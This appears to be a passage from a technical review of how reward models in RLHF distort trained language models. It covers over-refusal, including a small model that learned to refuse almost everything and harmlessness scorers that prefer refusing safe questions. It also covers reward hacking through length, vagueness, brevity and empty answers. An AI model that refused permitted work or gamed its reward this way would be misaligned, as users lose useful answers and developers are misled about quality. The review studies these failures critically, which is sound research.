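They used the GRPO algorithm to train four models on 7,880 prompts: 4,000 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), 3,000 ordinary instructions and 880 openly harmful questions. GPT-4.1 then rated the helpfulness and harmfulness of what users would see after filtering. Blocked answers got the lowest helpfulness score.

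| Model | Helpfulness before, all prompts | Change | Helpfulness before, ordinary prompts | Change | Change in harmfulness, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | −0.73 | 3.14 | −1.90 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | +0.03 | 3.55 | +0.06 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | +0.04 | 3.46 | +0.06 | −0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | +0.04 | 3.58 | +0.04 | −0.09 |

The smallest model ended up refusing nearly everything, while the others became safer and stayed about as helpful as before. Ball and Haupt suggest that the smallest model lacked the capacity to optimise the reward. But refusing everything does optimise it, or very nearly, because the classifier presumably gives a refusal the top safety score, the same as it gives a useful, harmless answer.

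The reward also gave the model little incentive to change its answers to ordinary instructions. Before training, the classifier already labeled 99% of the smallest model's answers to those prompts with at least 90% confidence, compared with 80% of its answers to jailbreaks. More likely, the model learned to refuse jailbreaks, failed to distinguish them from ordinary requests, and was not corrected because refusals scored well on both. Ball and Haupt didn't test this explanation, but they found that adding a helpfulness reward prevented the collapse. The smallest model's helpfulness then rose by 0.13, though its harmfulness fell by only 0.09.

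The size effect makes endpoints hard to interpret. The reward has the same gap at both model sizes, but the 7B model happens not to fall into it. A developer who tried the reward only on the 0.5B model might therefore wrongly conclude that it favours refusals, and one who tried it only on the 7B model might wrongly conclude that it has no flaw. A 7B model can still collapse with other classifiers. When Ball and Haupt replaced Llama Guard 2 with weaker classifiers, the 7B model's helpfulness fell by 0.89 with ShieldGemma-2B and by 0.31 with the much smaller Granite Guardian. Some of that loss could come from blocked answers instead of refusals, since the reward also gives credit for plainly unsafe text.

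Size seems to help less when the reward model has learned to favour refusals. Anthropic's overcautious policy had 52 billion parameters. At OpenAI, a medium-sized policy trained on the corrected human data refused 25% of harmless prompts, and a large one refused 16% on the same automated test. (The 25% assumes that the headings for safety and over-refusal are swapped in Mu and colleagues' appendix, as they appear to be.) The large model had used about 200 times as much effective compute as the medium-sized one, but it refused only about a third less often.

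### What harmlessness scorers prefer

Researchers can also test preference models directly, without training a policy. Bai and colleagues trained preference models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the mix from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%. The models trained on only one kind of comparison scored far below chance on the other. A model trained only on harmlessness thus tends to prefer the reply that people found less helpful.

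Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) examined this conflict in more detail in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, using six base models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, three random seeds, and either the harmlessness data, the helpfulness data or both. They tested the reward models on pairs of replies from public benchmarks. The table gives their average accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

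| Test | Correct choice | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe questions that sound dangerous | The answer | 6% | 91% | 64% |
| XSTest, dangerous questions | The refusal | 99% | 12% | 86% |
| AlpacaEval Easy | GPT-4 Turbo's answer over that of Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model | 18% | 87% | 88% |
| LLMBar Neighbor | The answer that follows the prompt, over one suited to a similar prompt | 74% | 23% | 21% |
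| LLMBar Manual | The better answer in pairs written by hand to mislead | 65% | 21% | 21% |

XSTest includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. The scorers trained on harmlessness nearly always rated refusals of these questions higher than answers.

More surprisingly, the scorers trained on harmlessness did much better than those trained on helpfulness on LLMBar's adversarial tests of helpfulness. In these tests, the wrong answer looks good but doesn't do what the user asked. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading answers.

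The AlpacaEval result makes this hard to believe. A scorer that could recognise bad answers would not prefer Alpaca 7B's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's in 82% of cases. A simpler explanation is that both kinds of scorer respond to the same surface feature, perhaps how fully a reply engages with the request, but one rewards it and the other penalises it. If two scorers disagreed on every pair, their accuracies would add up to 100%, and in the table's five rows the sums range from 86% to 110%. On the adversarial tests, where the wrong answer is designed to be impressive, a bias against impressive answers leads to the right choice for the wrong reason. This explanation remains an inference, because averages can't confirm that the scorers disagree on individual pairs.

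When Tanwar and Atanasova switched off the most active 10% of neurons in the harmlessness scorers, accuracy fell by 12 points on LLMBar Neighbor and rose by 18 on AlpacaEval Easy. This looks like the removal of a single bias, but it supports that explanation only weakly, because both accuracies moved towards 50%, as they would if the damage had just made the scorers guess more.

A second, more informative experiment tested the most active neurons that the two kinds of scorer shared. About half were shared, where chance would give 30%. The researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from each kind of scorer into the scorers trained on both datasets. They recorded +1 when the two copies moved a test result in the same direction and −1 when they moved it in opposite directions. On harmlessness tests the average was −0.50, against +0.38 for randomly chosen neurons. On helpfulness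 tests it was close to zero. So at least for harmlessness, the same neurons seem to push the score in opposite directions depending on the training data.

A reward's label is therefore not a reliable indication of what it measures. This matters for the published fronts because one of Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness scorers has the same base model and training data as Ray2333's and agrees with annotators about as often. Their scorer rated the answer above the refusal for only 3% of the safe XSTest questions. If Ray2333's scorer is similar, a policy trained against it would usually get a higher reward for refusing a safe question, such as one about yogurt, than for answering it.

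### Is refusing the correct maximum?

One might object that a refusal does no harm, so a reward that measures only harm should give it the highest score. On this view, the harmlessness reward works correctly, and the developer's mistake was leaving out helpfulness.

For harmful requests, the objection is largely right. *Constitutional AI* calls evasive replies "completely harmless". It also reports a second measure of harm, in which a model trained to predict people's harmfulness ratings, from 0 to 4, scored replies to 64 red-teaming prompts. By this measure, the policy trained on human labels became steadily less harmful during training. Its harmlessness rating from crowdworkers, however, declined over the later stages, probably because the researchers had told them to mark down evasive replies. Curt refusals had done well under the original standard, which didn't require an explanation.

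Safe requests provide a better test. A reward that measured only harm would score a good answer to a safe question about the same as a refusal. If the refusal scores clearly higher, the reward is wrong about harm, whatever weight helpfulness has. Ball and Haupt's reward passes this test because the two replies score roughly the same, and adding a helpfulness reward, as the objection recommends, did prevent the collapse. The HH-RLHF harmlessness scorers fail it, preferring the refusal for 94% of the safe XSTest questions, where breaking ties at random would give 50%. The 94% figure doesn't measure how much higher the refusals scored, and with a strong KL penalty small differences would hardly affect a policy. The XSTest questions also contain alarming words on purpose, but the refusal about yogurt suggests that the problem extends to questions without them.

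The objection also doesn't explain OpenAI's first policy, which refused every harmless prompt even though 99% of the comparisons concerned helpfulness. Scoring refusals and helpful answers equally was itself an error there, because a reward meant to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness should score the helpful answer much higher.

Mu and colleagues also trained a policy whose only reward on safety-related prompts came from a language model grading its responses against written rules. The rules required a short apology and a refusal for dangerous requests, and compliance for harmless ones. This policy refused 9% of harmless prompts, compared with 6% for a policy that also had the helpfulness reward, a difference within the noise. A safety reward used alone therefore need not lead to blanket refusals, although it would be fair to call a rule requiring compliance a helpfulness reward.

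The remedy depends on how the harmlessness reward model scores refusals and good answers to safe questions. If it scores them equally, adding a helpfulness reward can break the tie. If it scores refusals higher, giving helpfulness more weight may offset the error in the finished policy, but correcting the reward model requires new comparisons that rank good answers to safe questions above refusals.

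## Long, hedged and uniform text from general preference rewards

Many developers train a single reward model on people's overall preferences instead of scoring helpfulness and harmlessness separately. That one reward gets all the weight, so every policy trained this way is an endpoint. People commonly complain that these policies' answers are too long, are vague or express the wrong degree of confidence, and all sound alike. Researchers have linked each complaint to a bias in reward models or in the preferences behind them, mostly by testing scores and ratings directly, because the policy's text rarely revealed the bias.

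### How much of the reward gain was length

By 2023, several groups had noticed that policies wrote longer answers after reinforcement learning, and most had dismissed this as a side effect of the PPO algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the reward was responsible. They trained Llama-7B reward models and policies on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to open questions. In Stack, the preferences came from upvotes on Stack Exchange's technical forums. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, and the instructions it was given determined which one counted as better.

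To separate the effect of length from other effects on reward, the researchers sorted answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they compared the average reward of the trained policy's answers with that of the reference policy's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each by the number of answers in its bucket, to get the gain that remains at equal length. Dividing that by the total gain gives the share that longer answers don't explain.

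| Dataset | Mean length before and after training (tokens) | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less certain than it looks because training more than doubled the length of the answers, so few buckets contained answers from both policies. With a KL coefficient three times as large, answers grew less and the share rose to 15%, so length still explained most of the gain. On Stack, the reference policy's answers were already close to the length limit, so the trained policy couldn't gain much by writing more.

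The last two columns compare trained policies with the reference policy, using OpenAI models as simulated annotators. For the length-only policies, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

1 − |length/L − 1|,

where L is a target length. This reward contains no information about whether an answer is correct or relevant, yet the policies trained on it won about as often as those trained on a reward model.

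The annotators did not always prefer longer answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons. Sampling eight answers from the reference policy and keeping the longest gave an average of 141 tokens but won only 48%. Removing the KL penalty also made the length-only policy's answers longer but worse on WebGPT and RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the policy from reaching the target length by repeating itself, so it had to add description instead. A modest push towards longer answers can therefore improve them, but the learned reward was flawed because it kept rewarding length well past that point. On WebGPT, it produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, with a win rate two percentage points higher.

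The researchers traced this to the preference data. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified these mild imbalances. Among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. The reward models learned little from most training pairs, because the score gap between the two answers stayed near zero. The pairs with large gaps mostly fit the rule that longer is better, and when a reward model confidently favoured the wrong answer, that answer was usually the longer one.

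Balancing the data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often worked well only on Stack. There, the correlation dropped to −0.09, and the policy's answers became shorter than the reference policy's and beat the standard policy's in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62.

Changes to PPO itself, such as a stronger KL penalty or a penalty on length, usually reduced the growth in length but never removed it, and some runs failed to raise the reward at all. This supports the view that the reward model was the main cause of the growth.

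Someone reading the trained policies' answers would have noticed the extra length but not the reason for it. The simulated annotators also judged the answers better on average, so the length could have been a by-product of answering more fully. Only the comparison at equal length showed how little else the policy had learned. Other kinds of reward can also lengthen answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites the same growth under rewards based on written criteria. These reward models also had flaws besides length. When Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a policy with PPO against a reward corrected for length, the gold score still fell.

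The fronts trained on HH-RLHF prompts may have the same flaw without showing it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) scored 4,000 answers with a reward model trained on the HH-RLHF comparisons and found that longer answers tended to score higher. The 128-token limit in He and colleagues' evaluation would partly hide this bias.

### Newer reward models penalise padding

A policy trained on a recent reward model may have the opposite problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench2, a standard benchmark. The fifth, included for contrast, was based on the older DeBERTa architecture.

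A language model wrote a wrong answer and a right answer to each of a set of grade-school maths problems, each about 180 words long. The same model then rewrote the right answer at more than twice the length. The test is whether the reward model scores the right answer above the wrong one, and whether padding the right answer changes the result.

| Reward model | Right answer wins when concise | Right answer wins when padded | Correlation of score with length across RewardBench2 |
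|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79% | 68% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85% | 71% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75% | 68% | 0.27 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81% | 56% | 0.37 |

DeBERTa could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they were about equally long, but it scored the right answer higher 84% of the time when that answer was padded. The four newer models did worse when the right answer was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. AllenAI's model scored a wrong answer above a padded right one in 44% of cases.

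The correlations between length and score in the last column are positive for all five models, but they don't necessarily contradict this, because they pool answers to many different prompts. If good answers are often longer, or if some prompts lead to answers that are both long and highly scored, the correlation will be positive even when extra length lowers the score of a given answer. Training compares answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within a prompt matters more. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the average size of that correlation across the five models was only 0.10. Singhal and colleagues had measured 0.55 to 0.72 three years earlier, though with other prompts and much weaker reward models.

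To test whether a single internal feature was responsible, Fein and colleagues looked at the reward models' activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its score. They averaged the activations for padded answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from each activation h before the final layer computed the score:

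h_new = h − (p · h) p.

AllenAI's accuracy on padded right answers rose from 56% to 76%, with no loss on concise ones. DeBERTa's fell from 84% to 47%, so its earlier accuracy had come from length alone. The five models' average accuracy on RewardBench2 changed by less than one point. A reward model's benchmark score can therefore stay almost the same whether or not it has a length bias.

Fein and colleagues didn't train a policy, so we can only infer what such an endpoint would look like. If the maths result carries over, a policy trained hard against AllenAI's model would learn to leave out explanation. Few readers would see its short, tidy answers as a symptom of a flawed reward. The flaw would be noticeable only when the missing steps mattered or when someone checked whether the answers were right.

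### Vague answers and overconfident ones

A model can pad an answer with words that don't change its claims, or it can claim less in an answer of the same length. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for a bias toward such vague answers and for four other biases: toward length, list formatting, jargon and agreement with the user.

Ordinary vague and specific answers differ in many other ways, so comparing them would not isolate vagueness. The researchers instead had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrite the result to weaken that feature. They compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original. Since GPT-4o wrote both versions, any side effects of rewriting should largely cancel out. For vagueness, the first instruction was to touch on many aspects of the topic without detail, and the second was to go deeper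 into one aspect at about the same length.

The researchers made 100 such pairs per feature and scored them with four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preferences. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided. Because the vagueness questions were about language processing research, the researchers judged those pairs themselves, which makes the human judgments for that feature less independent.

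The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60% of pairs, while people preferred it in 34%. They scored the version with jargon higher in 48% of pairs, while people preferred it in 21%. They favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs, and their choice differed from the human majority's in more than half. They favoured the version with lists in 90% of pairs, but human choices mostly matched theirs. They favoured the flattering version, which agreed with the user, slightly less often than people did.

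Reward models and people also disagreed on more than 50% of the pairs that differed mainly in jargon. If they had chosen independently, at rates of 48% and 21% respectively, they would have disagreed on about 49%. So the reward models' choices on these pairs apparently contained almost no information about people's choices.

One of the printed examples compares two answers to the question of how researchers have studied the generation of clarifying questions. The specific answer describes a shift to particular neural networks and what they made possible. The vague one covers objectives, data, technology, evaluation, applications and challenges, with a general phrase for each. People chose the specific answer, but the reward models scored the vague one higher. The vague answer is also set out under headings, and the same reward models also score structured text higher, so part of the measured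 preference for vagueness could be a preference for format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the causes in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was a list, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. As with length, a moderate imbalance in the data seems to have grown in the scores. They suggest that annotators may have penalised vague answers less because general statements are harder to prove wrong.

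Training the reward models on only 1,000 new comparisons, in which an ordinary answer beat a deliberately vague one, reduced their preference for vague answers by 30 points and their disagreement with people by 23. Their scores on the RewardBench benchmark barely changed. But this method requires someone to name the feature in advance, so it would have missed the preference for redundant whitespace that an automated search later found in reward models.

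Fein and colleagues tested hedging, and their result at first seems to point the other way. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer to multiple-choice questions. A reasonable scorer could mark a right answer down a little for this, but should still rank it above a wrong one. Instead, the rate at which right answers beat wrong ones fell by 9 to 31 percentage points, depending on the reward model, and by 22.6 on average. On maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged right answer above a plainly stated wrong one in only 26.5% of cases.

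When both answers were wrong, the models should have preferred the hedged one to the unhedged one, but Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version of a wrong maths answer less than 1% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI's model on a set of general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time. The bias was again easy to remove, as subtracting a single direction from the activations reduced the penalty on hedged right answers to less than four points in every model.

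The two results are compatible because vagueness differs from doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues give this example of a vague answer about the benefits of exercise: "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." It makes four claims and expresses no doubt about any of them. A scorer that rewards coverage and a sure tone, and does little to check the content, would score it higher than a specific answer. It would also score "The answer is 12" higher than a hedged version. The tasks also differ in how much answers can vary. An answer to a research question can mention many topics, but a multiple-choice question has one short answer, so only the tone can change.

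This explanation is plausible but untested. The two papers used different reward models, and a single model might have only one of the biases.

Neither test covers caveats added to a definite answer, such as the advice in the answer about South Africa's president to check a recent source, or the advice in the answer about fruit to consult a doctor. Heavily hedged endpoints often contain such caveats. A reward model could penalise "I'm not entirely sure" and still reward a caveat at the end, where it adds length and looks responsible. So Fein and colleagues' result makes it less likely that endpoints are hedged because general preference rewards favour expressions of doubt, but it leaves the other explanations open.

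Either bias would have been hard to detect by reading endpoint text. Vague text can sound comprehensive to people who don't know the subject, which is why Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't leave those judgements to crowdworkers. Overconfidence is even harder to detect, because a direct answer is desirable when it is correct. A reader would have to check many answers and compare how confident they sound with how often they are correct. Developers can also introduce overconfidence while trying to fix length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists expressed confidence among the features most likely to replace length as a bias when developers penalise length.

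### A preference for familiar wording

A policy can also write answers that are all acceptable but nearly identical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, asked a chatbot five times for a joke about coffee. Each time, the joke was that the coffee had filed a police report because it "got mugged".

They blame what they call typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, even when it is no better. Psychologists have long documented related effects, for instance that people like things more after seeing them repeatedly. To describe the effect on a reward, Zhang and colleagues use the reference policy's log-probability as a measure of how typical a response is:

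r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

Here r_true is the real quality of the response, α is the strength of the bias, and ε(x) is noise that depends only on the prompt. Substituting this reward into the tilting formula gives

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β) · exp(α · log π_ref(y|x)/β) · exp(ε(x)/β).

The last factor is the same for every response to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The factor before it equals π_ref(y|x) raised to the power α/β. Combining it with the first factor gives

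π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y)/β).

When α is positive, the power is above one, so raising the probabilities to that power and rescaling them shifts probability from rare responses to common ones. Among responses of equal quality, the policy more often picks those the reference policy was already most likely to write. The effect grows as β shrinks, so it should be strongest at a heavily optimised endpoint.

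Zhang and colleagues measured α on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and estimated how well typicality predicted which answer people found more helpful. With Llama 3.1 405B as the measure of typicality, α was 0.57, and with GLM 4.5 it was 0.65, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.4 to 1.5 times the odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was also the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, depending on the dataset and the language model. GPT-4 annotated one of these datasets, so the tendency isn't limited to people.

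The formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, but the researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per token, so these numbers cannot be used directly. If all responses have T tokens, the average is the total divided by T, and the power should be 1 + α/(βT).

A two-answer example makes the difference clear. Suppose two coffee jokes are equally funny and 20 tokens long, and the reference policy tells the first twice as often as the second. With α = 0.57, the formula gives these results:

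| Case | β | Power | Odds of first joke to second | Share of first joke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 1 | 2 : 1 | 67% |
| α applied to the whole response | 0.1 | 6.7 | 104 : 1 | 99% |
| α applied to the average per token | 0.1 | 1.29 | 2.4 : 1 | 71% |
| α applied to the average per token | 0.01 | 3.85 | 14 : 1 | 94% |

The measured bias would nearly eliminate the second joke if it applied to the whole response. But it was measured per token, and applied that way it hardly matters at β = 0.1 and becomes serious only at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, a 200-token story would again have a power of only 1.29. But even a small power can matter when reference probabilities are far apart. If one response is a million times as likely as another, a power of 1.29 multiplies that ratio by about 50.

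α may also partly measure something other than typicality bias. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, and a clearer or better organised answer may be both more helpful and more predictable. Length could also contribute, since the regression didn't control for it. Later tokens are usually easier to predict because more text precedes them, which raises the average predictability of long answers. If HelpSteer's raters liked longer answers, some of that preference would be counted as typicality bias.

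### Losing diversity without a flawed reward

Even a perfect reward can make a policy repetitive. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that without a KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, if there is only one. This may be fine for a question with one right answer, but not for a user who asks for a joke several times and wants a different one each time.

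With a KL penalty the collapse is only partial, and the tilting formula shows how it differs from typicality bias. If the reward contains no typicality term and the two jokes are equally funny, their odds stay at 2 : 1 however small β becomes. If the rarer joke is instead better by 0.1 points, training at β = 0.01 multiplies its odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the common joke almost disappears. In theory, strong optimisation moves the policy towards the best response, while typicality bias moves it towards the response most likely under the reference policy. One could tell the two effects apart by checking whether training changed the relative odds of equally good responses.

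Real training blurs this distinction, because a policy can drop some of several equally good responses without any bias in the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers in several fields have seen policies settle on a few outcomes when many others would have earned the same reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one way this can happen when the reward only marks answers as valid or invalid. A network usually can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, so training looks for the closest one it can represent. The distance from a policy π to the ideal is

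KL(π ‖ π_ref) − μ/β + constant,

where μ is the share of the policy's answers that are valid. When β is small, the second term dominates. A policy that repeats one safe answer and is valid 100% of the time then beats a varied policy that is valid 98% of the time, although the varied one is closer to the reference policy.

This argument doesn't depend on human preferences. *PRISM* (2026, unrelated to the feedback dataset of the same name) reports repeated solution patterns in reasoning tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, so typicality bias in raters can't explain them.

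The experiments on typicality bias also suggest that it explains only part of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues measured how much poems written for the same prompt differed in meaning at successive stages of training Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Diversity was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and 10.8% after DPO on preference pairs. About 70% of the total loss therefore came before any preference training. Some of the base model's diversity may also have been worthless, since a model that doesn't yet follow instructions can drift off the subject. Preference training then halved the remaining diversity, but the experiment can't show how much of that was due to typicality bias and how much to strong optimisation. Separating the two would require a second policy, trained equally hard on preferences without the bias.

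The proposed remedy is to ask the model for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. This kept the diversity of Tulu's poems at around 30% after preference training, so the model could still give varied answers when prompted differently. But the remedy could work whatever had made the model repetitive, so its success is weak evidence about the cause.

Of the three defects, uniformity is the most likely to be missed in endpoint text, because papers on Pareto fronts often print only one answer for each prompt and weighting, which can't show whether answers vary. Sampling 30 answers to the same prompt would reveal the uniformity but not its cause, which could be a biased reward, a small β or the earlier fine-tuning.

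Showing that the reward is at fault requires testing its scores. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to annotators' ratings instead, so a trained reward model could have a weaker or stronger bias than they measured. Fein and colleagues came closer by testing whether their five reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. They computed how probable a response was under one language model compared with the median of several others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. If the favoured style is the reference policy's own, training would push the policy further into its existing habits. But comparing with the median removes whatever is probable under all the language models, so the test leaves out the general preference for familiar wording that α is meant to capture.

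## Short and empty answers from accuracy rewards

Although general preference rewards have mostly made answers longer, rewards for correctness can make them shorter, because a policy can make fewer mistakes in a shorter answer.

### Truthful answers that say nothing

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested language models on 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. They point out that a model that replies "No comment" to every question is perfectly truthful by this definition, so they also graded whether each answer was informative.

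| Who answered | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, ordinary prompt | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-3, told to reply "I have no comment" unless certain | 58% | 21% |
| Smallest UnifiedQA model | 58% | 8% |
| A person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

Instructing GPT-3 to stay silent when unsure nearly tripled its truthfulness, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only three points. UnifiedQA matched that truthfulness with about one three-thousandth of GPT-3's parameters, mostly by giving answers of little use. Neither model was trained on the truthfulness score, but a policy trained on that score alone could reach the maximum without knowing any of the answers.

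### Factual precision

A long answer makes many claims, so researchers often score it by its factual precision:

precision = supported claims / all claims.

A claim is supported if a checker, usually a language model with a search engine, finds evidence for it. Suppose a user asks for a biography of Marie Curie. The answer "Marie Curie was a scientist" makes one claim, which is supported, so its precision is 100%. An answer that makes ten claims, nine of them supported, has a precision of 90%, though almost any reader would prefer it. Adding a claim raises the expected precision only if the claim's probability of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision, so adding claims to an answer with 100% precision can lower its precision but not raise it.

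A policy can also raise precision by saying more. If an answer makes five right claims and five wrong ones, its precision is 50%. A model that can't tell which claims are wrong can add ten safe facts and reach 75% (15 of 20), even if those facts have little to do with the question.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, describe both problems. They write that optimising for factuality alone taught the model to give much shorter answers. In another early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is identified him as an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent both, they added terms for detail and relevance to the reward:

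F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · B.

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several settings of λ and μ and averaged the results over six benchmarks. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

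| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

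With precision alone, the model made more supported claims than before. Chen and colleagues found that the win rate fell because some of the facts were less relevant. One reason the model did not become terse may be the "+ 1" in the denominator, which they included to avoid dividing by zero. It gives the one-sentence biography a score of 1/2 and the ten-sentence one 9/11, reversing their order. The original model's precision was 45%, which also left a lot of room to raise the score with safe facts.

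Adding the detail term made the answers even less relevant, while the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% with almost no loss of precision. The detail bonus is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two runs, though, and some of it may be chance. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05.

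Answers did shrink at an earlier stage, before reinforcement learning, when the researchers sampled ten answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9% and the number of supported claims fell by a quarter, to 17.5. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, which may have contributed to these changes. GPT-4o still preferred the shorter answers 51% of the time, so losing detail did less damage than adding irrelevant facts. No human raters checked these results.

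### Shorter answers that are still right

In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that answers questions about images, including many maths problems. Where an answer could be checked, a rule marked it right or wrong, and a learned reward model scored the rest. During training, the accuracy reward rose while the answers became steadily shorter. Gulhane and Indurthi call this reward hacking through brevity and say that it often made answers incomplete or wrong.

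Their remedy compares several answers to the same question. If a wrong answer is shorter than the shortest right one, it receives the penalty

−min(length of shortest right answer − length of this answer, P_max),

where P_max caps the penalty. Right answers receive no penalty, however short they are. A policy can therefore still be brief, but it can't give up early and guess at no extra cost. With this term, the length of the answers stabilised.

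The length term had a less clear effect on accuracy. Adding it raised the score on MathVerse from 41.9 to 44.5 and on MathVista from 67.4 to 68.0, but lowered the scores on the other three reasoning benchmarks. The average over all five was 43.1 with or without it. Even without the length term, the trained model scored well above the original on the maths benchmarks. If short answers had seriously hurt accuracy, preventing them should have raised the average. Much of the lost text was probably unnecessary for getting the answer right, although someone who wanted an explanation might still have missed it.

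### Why rewards for correctness can also lengthen answers

How a correctness reward affects answer length depends on how it combines judgements of individual claims. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, T5-large, to answer questions from Wikipedia passages using three rewards. A relevance reward gave +1 or −1 to each part of a sentence, a factuality reward gave +1 or −1 to each sentence, and a completeness reward scored the whole answer. They then removed one reward at a time, leaving two in each run.

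| Rewards | Parts without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

The reward models themselves produced the first three columns. Without the relevance reward, the policy copied long stretches of the passages. Without the factuality reward, its answers became shorter and less accurate. When asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, this policy answered $2 billion, which the passage gives as the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation for victims. So short answers can come from too little weight on factuality as well as too much.

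The factuality reward made answers longer here because the policy received the sum of the sentence scores. Ten sentences with one mistake earn 9 − 1 = 8 points, while a single safe sentence earns 1, so the sum favors the longer answer, whereas precision would favor the single sentence. Before reward training, 74% of sentences passed the factuality check, so an average sentence earned 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48 points. Only 51% of sentence parts passed the relevance check, so an average part earned close to zero, and background information probably earned less. This would explain why the relevance reward shortened answers even though its scores were also summed.

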